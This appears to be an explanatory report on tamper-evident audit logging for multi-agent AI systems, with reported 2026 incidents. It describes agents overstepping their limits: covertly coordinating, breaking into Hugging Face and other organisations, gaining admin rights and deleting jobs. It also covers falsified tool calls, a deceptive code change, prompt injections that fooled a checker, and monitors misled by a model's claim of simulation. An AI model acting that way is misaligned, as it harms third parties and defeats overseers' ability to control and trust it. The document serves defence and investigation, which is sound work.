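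These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. They now cover memory operations. Latitude, a commercial tracing service, lists in its *Memory* documentation the fields it reads from spans for these operations: the operation, the store, the record, the number of records, the search query and the content. The fields don't include the record's earlier text, but Latitude keeps every write in full and computes the changes between them. It also lists every read of a record, with the query that found it. For M1, this would show C's read at 10:50 if C's developer had attached the record's identifier to the search result. Without identifiers, Latitude groups such reads together, and nobody could tell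 which note C had read.

Agent Mesh, by contrast, excludes tool arguments, prompts and responses from its records so that customers' personal data does not spread into the logs. The records name the user, the agent, the tool and the session, and show whether the call succeeded. For version 42, an auditor would learn that agent B had used a tool that writes files, which the shared repository account conceals, but would learn nothing about refunds. Agent Mesh also logs granted permissions at the "debug" level, so an operator who kept only ordinary messages would lose the evidence that the user's permissions had allowed the tool.

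The worry about privacy is reasonable. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can contain passwords, confidential documents and long-term memories of users. But leaving out all content goes too far, because it makes the first question unanswerable. Shah and Kathrotia propose a better compromise, where the audit record holds hashes and labels while the full text is kept in an encrypted or restricted store. An investigator can then see that A and B had the same version in their prompts without opening the text, and can ask for it when the case requires it.

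### A test on 240 runs

To find out whether the extra fields help, Shah and Kathrotia built all eight wrappers in the Python programming language and tried them on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were harmless. These included approved actions that needed special permission, compactions, merged memories, delegations and clean rollbacks, so that a crude detector would have plenty to be wrong about. The other 120 contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

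- outside text with a planted instruction and a false statement of its own source
- compaction that dropped a user's constraint, either outright or by paraphrasing it
- consolidation that gave a memory more authority than its source had
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left earlier state on the model's server
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted content

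The researchers compared their records with OpenTelemetry spans and with a plain log of tool calls. They measured how many faulty runs each log exposed, how many harmless runs it wrongly flagged, and how often working backwards through it led to the exact step where the fault began.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
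| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans held no lasting record of approvals, so the detector flagged many actions that somebody had approved. It also missed false sources and rewriting inside the harness. With the tool-call log, the detector raised no false alarms, but it missed reused approvals, state left on the server, and untrusted text that had travelled through memory. With transfer records, the simple checks missed ten of the 120 faults, and in all ten a constraint had been lost when compaction paraphrased it. The full set of checks missed two faults.

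Removing fields from the full record shows which ones an investigator needs most. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the input and output fields, to 65.0% without the fields for authority and server state, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after rewriting. This ranking probably depends on the mix of faults. Removing the text comparison caused a drop of 18 runs, slightly fewer than the 20 runs of a single kind of fault, and a test with more compaction faults would have made that field look more important.

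Writing the records takes little time or storage. Across 20,000 calls, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, where the harness compares identifiers before and after. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full copies. Screenshots are much larger and can take up gigabytes in a run with a thousand transfers. The measured delays also exclude checks that use a model, each of which adds a model call. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured the overhead of checking for lost constraints or how well it works on real failures.

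The test is weaker evidence than its 98.3% rate suggests. The same researchers designed the record, the detector and the faults, and each kind of fault corresponds to something the record was built to hold. The runs were controlled trials rather than live work, and none used agents that operate web pages or desktop programs through screenshots. None of the six faults was an unapproved edit to a rule file that other agents then loaded. The absence of false alarms could also be luck. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, 120 harmless runs would still produce no alarm about 30% of the time, and a company with thousands of runs a day would get dozens of false alarms daily.

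The comparison between logs is more convincing than the percentages, because no detector can recover an approval or a source that the harness never recorded. The design depends on nobody having tampered with the harness, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that even then an attacker could flood it with events or steer an agent towards a channel that no wrapper covers.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

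Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness that receives this text can store it. The fields for version 42 show what B had in its prompt and what it wrote, but not how it got from one to the other. If B's reasoning included a remark that the supplier's terms had changed and the company's file was out of date, that would suggest B had innocently confused two companies' policies. If the reasoning instead mentioned an instruction on the page to raise the limit, the company would suspect an attack and want to know which other agents had visited the site.

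A record of the model's reasoning may not describe what produced the edit. Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning is text the model wrote, not an observation of the computation behind its output. The model can cite a passage that did not affect the edit and omit a memory that did. They class links drawn from reasoning as "declared", their weakest category, below links the harness recorded and links inferred afterwards. Reasoning can also repeat confidential material from the prompt. Some companies will not be able to record it, because standard tracing does not expose a model's private reasoning.

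On balance, a company should keep the model's reasoning where it can, in the restricted store with the full transcripts and marked as the model's account. It should never use that reasoning to fill in the source or authority fields. If B had written that the finance manager approved the new limit, the authority field would still read "none", and the false claim would be worth investigating. If B's reasoning never mentioned the supplier, the supplier's page could still have influenced the edit, because it was in the prompt when B made the edit.

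## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and available

An agent that can edit the company's refund rule may also be able to edit the log of who edited it. The harness should therefore write every audit record to a store that no agent can change.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most current agents keep their log in a simple JSON text file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. If the harness and the agent's commands run under the same user account, any command that can edit a project file can probably edit the log too. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in have already had to deal with altered transcripts.

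Operating systems such as Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add lines but not change earlier ones. An administrator can remove the mark, so a safer design sends each record immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries and has no command for changing old ones.

Rollback is another reason to store the log separately. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a rollback cuts turns from the session history, so the harness must keep its log and its list of active approvals somewhere else. If the refund company kept the log in the same folder as the instruction file, restoring the folder to its state at 09:00 would erase the record of agent B's edit.

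When there are several agents, someone also has to make sure their records can be combined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. If agents C and D kept separate logs and their clocks differed by ten minutes, an auditor could not tell whether C read note M1 before or after D wrote it.

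### Chaining the entries

A protected store still has administrators, and one of them may have a reason to rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The hashes it uses are also called digests, and H stands for the function that computes them. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. For each record rᵢ, the harness computes

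hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each digest depends on its own record and, through the previous digest, on every record before it.

The table shows three entries from the refund example, with invented digests shortened to four characters. Somebody has changed "agent B" to "human editor" in the first record, and the last column gives the digests an auditor would then compute from the records.

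| Entry | Original record | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04, agent B writes version 42 | 7c1e | 2f88 |
| 2 | 10:10, agent A loads version 42 | 93ab | 51d0 |
| 3 | 10:45, agent D writes note M1 | e05d | b6c4 |

If the forger changes only the record, its digest no longer matches the stored 7c1e. Replacing 7c1e with 2f88 moves the mismatch to the second entry, because H(2f88 ‖ r₂) is 51d0 and the log has 93ab. But the forger can replace all three digests, which makes the chain consistent again, and an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

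An auditor who received the third digest, e05d, at 10:45 would see that it is now b6c4. The latest digest must therefore be held by someone the forger doesn't control, though that person doesn't need access to the log.

Whoever controls the log can still rewrite everything added since the last digest went out. Suppose the company sends its auditors a digest every hour. B makes its edit after the 10:00 digest, and C makes the last bad payment at 10:50. An intruder who took over the log server at 10:55 could rewrite the record of the entire incident before the 11:00 digest. Sending a digest every minute would add little overhead and leave only the last minute of entries exposed.

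### Proving one entry among a million

Checking an old entry against the latest digest of a chain requires every later record. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter. Let a, b, c and d be the digests of four records. The log keeper hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results together:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the log keeper supplies the record and the hashes d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes c from the record, combines it with d, and combines that result with H(a ‖ b). If the final hash matches a root the auditor already holds, the record is genuine.

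Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A million records need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor sees one record and those 20 digests. The company could prove to the supplier that B had fetched the supplier's page without revealing any customer's refund.

These methods are much older than AI agents. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might later capture. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who finds the current key cannot compute the earlier ones, and so cannot forge earlier entries.

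*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for a keeper that nobody trusts. The log is stored as a hash tree, which lets the keeper prove that an event is still present and that today's log extends yesterday's. For a log of 80 million events, the proof for one event took 3 kilobytes, where a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, uses similar trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can find certificates issued without permission.

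### What it costs for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to agents' actions. Its software chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It combines the tree's root Mₜ with the previous batch's value, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), and publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next batch's published value no longer matches the value recomputed from the remaining records.

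The researchers timed the software on 10,000 simulated events, adding one layer at a time.

| Log | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured records in a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed blockchain entries | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds to record an event, about 27 microseconds more than plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. A delay of several milliseconds occurs once per batch, when the software builds the tree and signs the entry. Both delays are tiny compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

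Publishing the digests of 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine usage measured on a test network with assumed fees. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of records unprotected. Batches of ten would reduce that to at most ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

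The researchers tested detection by tampering with the log at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, and missed the final entry each time because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle trees caught all of them, provided the forger did not alter the stored tree. Neither method could detect an operator who kept two versions of the log and showed them to different people. Comparing each version with the published digests exposed all ten such cases. These perfect scores follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

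Most companies do not need a blockchain for their audit records. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper where both sides have agreed on an auditor. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They did not test their own approach against the cheaper ones.

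Addington's *From Playbooks to Decisions* describes a similar log for security agents, in which one agent proposes an action, another authorises it and a third carries it out. The system chains their signed decisions and regularly stores a Merkle root in a separate log. This added an average of 22 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for the model. The test was small, with 50 simulated scenarios and two analysts, but it also suggests that a protected log would not slow agents down much.

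### False entries in an unaltered log

A hash chain protects the integrity of entries after the harness writes them, but it doesn't guarantee that every relevant event has an entry or that the entries are correct. If B falsely claimed to have a finance manager's approval and the harness recorded that approval, the chain would preserve the false entry.

The replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite shows how an attacker can exploit this. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded agent tasks through an automatic checker. One rule flagged any bank transfer to a payee that had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data, and another flagged emails to anyone not in the user's contacts. The researchers then added a single line naming the attacker's account or address to the text the agent had read.

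When the line looked like a directory entry, the checker accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. For email, the figure was 99.0% of 203 runs. Quoting the line as part of a forwarded message worked equally well, but mentioning the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect. These were replays of old runs, so the planted line changed only the checker's verdict. A hash chain would not have helped, because the checker could still accept the attacker when the log preserved the planted line exactly as it arrived.

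Kekatos and colleagues fixed the rule so that it accepted a payee as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. The planted lines then no longer worked. The new rule caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as the old one. It would still fail against an attacker who could forge a matching lookup or control the tool that answered it.

The weak rule and the repaired one gave identical results on logs that nobody had tampered with, so a company that tests its checker only on such logs would miss the flaw.

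The same principle should apply to changes in shared instructions. An approval should count only if the harness requested it and received the answer through that request. A claim on the supplier's page that finance has approved a $500 limit should not count, however official it looks, because it isn't a reply to a request from the harness.

### Events that nobody recorded

Some records are missing because the system gave the event no opportunity to happen. None of the 6,899 runs that Kekatos and colleagues took from AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, contained an explicit approval, because the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, another test suite, the agent must ask before it changes anything, and the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A company could add an approval field to every record and find it empty because its agents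 never ask for approval.

Some events never reach the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete log, because their software cannot record an action that bypasses it. They suggest that special hardware could eventually let outsiders verify that the approved recording software is running. The log would still have some gaps, such as messages between agents on a channel the software does not cover.

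How much a gap in the record matters depends on what the record is used for. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of shared memory in which blocking the leaks of private data it measured required recording 75–90% of the lineage. But an investigation can fail because a single entry is missing, such as C's read of M1.

A company can find some gaps by comparing the log with records kept elsewhere. If the payment provider's statement lists four refunds over $50, the log should contain four payments, each with its approval or the word "none". Every version in the repository should have a matching write record. If the harness numbers entries consecutively, a missing number shows that an entry disappeared after it was numbered. Regular "still running" entries let the company tell a quiet hour from a broken logger.

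Reads are harder to check because loading a file usually leaves no trace outside the audit log. The harness could refuse to load shared instructions or carry out an action until it has saved the record. This rule would stop work whenever the log server failed, so a company might apply it only to instruction files, shared memory and payments.

### The Anthropic logging gap

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that one setting had disabled both a safety control and the record of what that control would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the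 gap in its August risk report.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report. An empty list of flags could mean either that nobody had asked anything dangerous or that no checks were running.

Anthropic could review the conversations later because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonable evidence that harm was limited, but its strength depends on how well Sonnet 5 identified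 the dangerous conversations.

Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. It had published an earlier risk report in February, while the gap was open, without considering the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blog thezvi (2026) also described the likelihood of similar mistakes as the main worry.

A company can give a control, such as a filter, and its log separate switches, so that turning off the control doesn't also turn off the log. It can then record every change to either switch in a third place. It should also periodically send the filter a harmless test item that should trigger a flag, so that somebody notices if no flag appears.

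*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) also describes a second case, in which Anthropic had no transcript because it did not log an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned of the problem only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. An investigator would want to know who wrote the old instructions and which other agents had loaded them.

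Even a complete log helps only if somebody reads it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitor checked just 0.2% of the type of internal traffic in which a series of cybersecurity incidents occurred. If each exchange had an independent 0.2% chance of being checked, the monitor would check at least one exchange in a run of 100 only about 18% of the time. Anthropic has been closing such gaps, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

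### Storing the full text

Audit records are small, but the transcripts behind them can grow quickly. The harness sends the whole prompt to the model at every step, so a simple logger that saves each prompt in full also saves the early messages again every time. If each of n steps adds k bytes, this takes about kn²/2 bytes, while saving each new piece once takes kn. For 1,000 steps of 2 kilobytes each, that is about 1 gigabyte compared with 2 megabytes, ignoring compaction. The harness should therefore store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash in the records.

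A hash can still reveal private information. If a record contains the plain hash of a six-digit customer number, anyone can hash all one million possible numbers and find the match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can match this way without the secret key. Screenshots must stay in the restricted store with the full text, because a hash cannot show an investigator what was on the screen. The harness can remove personal details from screenshots before saving them.

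A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, but removing an entry from a hash chain makes the chain look tampered with. Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by chaining only a hash of each event and encrypting the event separately. Destroying the decryption key then makes the event unreadable while leaving the chain intact.

Their way of making the keys complicates this. A master secret generates one key for each batch of 100 events, and that key generates a separate key for each event. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the other 97. Deleting one event's key is not enough, because the batch key can generate it again. The operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key, but the master secret can regenerate that key too. A company that expects many deletion requests would do better to create an independent random key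 for each event, although it would have to store many more keys.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Whether it does depends partly on whether the remaining data, such as times and tool names, can still identify a person. If a plain hash of a short message remains, someone could also guess the message and check the guess against the hash.

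### How long to keep it

A fixed retention period works poorly for shared instructions. D's note M1 might sit in memory for a year before another agent acts on it. If the company had deleted D's transcript after a month, nobody could then trace the note to version 43 of the instruction file, which D had loaded five minutes before writing it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore say that a company must keep any part of a transcript that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. Similarly, the company should keep the evidence behind a line in an instruction file for at least as long as it keeps the line and any notes copied from it.

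Keeping a complete record can conflict with a duty to delete. If the company has to erase a transcript, it should first find the notes that depend on it, then remove them or have a person confirm them again from another source. Otherwise it would keep the notes after destroying the means of checking them. During an investigation, the company should stop routine deletion of the relevant records, as far as the law allows.

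Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. That could be long enough for an investigator who notices a bad edit within days, but it would be too short for a note that agents keep using for months. Customers who had asked Anthropic to store nothing may find it too long.

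The company also needs a second copy of the log's text, under a different administrator, because a published digest can prove that a log existed but can't restore its contents if they are lost.

### Who may read it

Most staff don't need the full transcripts. An engineer looking into slow responses can work with times and tool names, while an investigator may need to read the transcripts of particular runs. The harness should log each time somebody opens a transcript, because transcripts contain customers' messages and company secrets. *The Singapore Consensus* also asks developers to give end users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

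Agents should have little or no access to the log. A model that reads B's transcript to help with an investigation also reads the supplier's page, including any instruction planted there, so it should not be able to edit shared instructions or the log.

Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a company has missed. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators need access to the monitoring system itself to run such a test, but they might need only the record, its key and a Merkle proof to check one disputed event.

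Evaluators can also work without seeing every conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied conversations by having Claude answer questions about them. This may protect users' privacy in research on broad patterns, but it would be a poor way to investigate an edit, because a model's answer could omit the one sentence that explains the edit.

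### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers, which develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, which use the systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

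None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An agent that only handles refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk. If the four agents screened job applicants, Article 12 could cover an edit to their shared instructions that created a risk or substantially modified the system. But the article doesn't mention instruction files or require a record of which agents read each version. Keeping logs for six months could also be too short for a memory note that lasts a year.

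Two American state laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an ordinary company to report what its refund agents did.

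Developers would rarely have to report an edit to shared instructions. California's definition of a reportable incident covers some cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, as well as a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly rewrote other agents' instructions to avoid monitoring might meet that last test, but an edit that raised a refund limit would not. A developer with 72 hours to report would have little time to work out which agents had read the edit, so it would need to have logged reads before the incident began.

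## What two large investigations could reconstruct

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to work out what their own agents had done to other organisations' computers. Nobody had designed the records for this purpose, so the two investigations show how much an auditor can learn from ordinary transcripts and server logs. Neither case centred on an instruction file, but OpenAI's agents did act on text that other agents had left in a shared place, as agent C did with note M1.

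### The OpenAI agents and the evidence they left

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a set of hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the models' reasoning and were often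 millions of words long.

The investigators needed both the board and the transcripts. The board preserved the agents' messages to each other, signed with names the agents had made up. The transcripts could show which run had written a message, which runs had read it and what those runs did next.

### Which transcripts to read

METR started with about 80 transcripts and soon had 285. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had used. To estimate how much was missing, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the runs that had produced them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it matched three to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and matched six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

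OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every transcript from those exercises between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The larger set added detail to METR's account and also corrected it. METR had thought that one common word on the board referred to a phase of some project, but the new transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

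Searching for signs of wrongdoing mostly finds the agents that did what the investigator already suspected. An auditor of a shared instruction file would do better to start with every run that touched the file, as OpenAI did with the board in its second search. A second source to compare against also helps, because nothing in the 285 transcripts showed that most of the activity was elsewhere.

### Estimating when things happened

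The transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a dated reply from a web server. (Often the agent could get such a reply only because it had internet access that OpenAI never intended.) Between two such moments, METR assumed that the steps were evenly spaced. If the agent saw time t₁ at step a and time t₂ at step b, the estimate for a step k between them was

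t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − a) / (b − a)

So if an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, step 140 would get 10:20.

To test the method, METR hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without one.

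OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. Twenty actions are too few to rule out occasional large errors, and METR still expects some estimates near the start or end of a transcript to be off by hours.

OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, provides another check because it includes a table of events timed to the minute. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's table has 09:41. METR puts the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's machines at around 16:00 the next day, and OpenAI has 16:07. The two reports are not fully independent, since METR took some technical details from earlier timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR reports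 that the agent found two credentials, while OpenAI reports 14.

Estimates like these are good enough to put the main events of a four-day incident in order, but they are much less useful for telling which of two agents acted first when they acted within a minute of each other.

### Tracing messages to their writers

With the larger set of transcripts, METR repeated its earlier test on 100 random messages. For 93 of them, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript stopped too early or a reset had wiped that part. It could not identify which agent wrote the last one.

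METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that its transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. The sample size was 100, so if 93 is the right count, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

The sample came only from the main board, but agents also left messages in other parts of the same server, on outside file-sharing services and in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on that server. The only evidence for the other channels is METR's impression, from scanning the transcripts, that they carried a small minority of the traffic.

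Working out who had read a message was harder. METR had a model pick out, from each stretch of transcript, the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message. This roughly identifies which agents relied on a message, but it leaves out reads that seemed unimportant, so it can't rule out that an agent read a given message. The method also turned up about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board ever held, probably because it counted many that agents had tried and failed to post.

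### Lost and doubtful history

Sometimes an agent's container (the isolated computer it worked in) reverted to an earlier state. This erased the recent part of the agent's transcript and memory, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages in its own name and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. That is a small loss for a study of general behaviour, and a log kept outside the containers would have prevented it.

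The copy of the board has a different weakness, which is that agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before it was made. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by then agents had gained administrator rights on the server. METR found agents that tried to tamper with messages but none that succeeded. It thinks tampering was unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it. However, agents regained administrator rights on 19 July, and METR had no transcripts from that day. A hash chain of the messages, with its latest digest held by an outsider, would have shown whether any had been edited or deleted.

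OpenAI handled an earlier board better. When agents overloaded the server at the start of July, staff took it offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a replacement. The new server started without the old messages, but OpenAI's report still dates the old board's first post to 17:06 on 12 May, presumably from the preserved copy.

METR also found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as it could tell, all of them were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, and neither report explains the difference.

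### What other logs added

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which came out before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. A later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the attacker had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs.

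That account describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", whereas METR counted about 700. Hundreds of agents that share credentials and machines can look like one from the outside, and only the transcripts could be used to tell them apart.

The two companies connected their investigations by comparing identifiers. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the break-in. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. Neither company needed to understand the other's logs to make the connection. This is a good reason for a company whose agents make payments or send messages to record the reference numbers that the bank or the recipient will also have.

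Sometimes one log corrects the reading of another. OpenAI's table dates the first message on the rebuilt server to 16:01 on 8 July. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and says the agent that wrote it had created some test folders about seven hours earlier. The 16:01 entry is probably one of those tests. Agents wrote messages by naming folders, so tests and messages look much the same in the server's log, and investigators needed the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

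### AI agents as analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says an investigation like this would have been impossible in that time without the agents.

The analysts made mistakes that took METR some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR searched for agents that had considered warning a person about the attack, the model returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. People can check ten cases by hand but not every claim in a thousand pages.

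The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. That approval should alarm an auditor, because those agents had no authority to approve anything.

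Anthropic found the same weakness when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most worrying of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitors treated that claim as true.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Using a model from a different developer would reduce this risk, as would requiring every claim to cite an exact place in the transcript. Such citations would also make errors easier to catch. AI analysts seem most useful for tasks whose answers someone can check, such as matching a message to the action that wrote it, and least useful for judging what an agent intended.

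Safety filters that block hacking material also hindered METR's analysts until OpenAI lifted the filters. According to Elastic, a software company that sells security tools, Hugging Face had to use its own AI analysts after commercial models refused to process the evidence. A company that expects to rely on AI analysts should make sure beforehand that they will process the evidence an attacker leaves.

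### Transcripts that nobody knew to search

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in the instructions for those tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

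The number of runs was large but incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI-driven search to decide which transcripts to include. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

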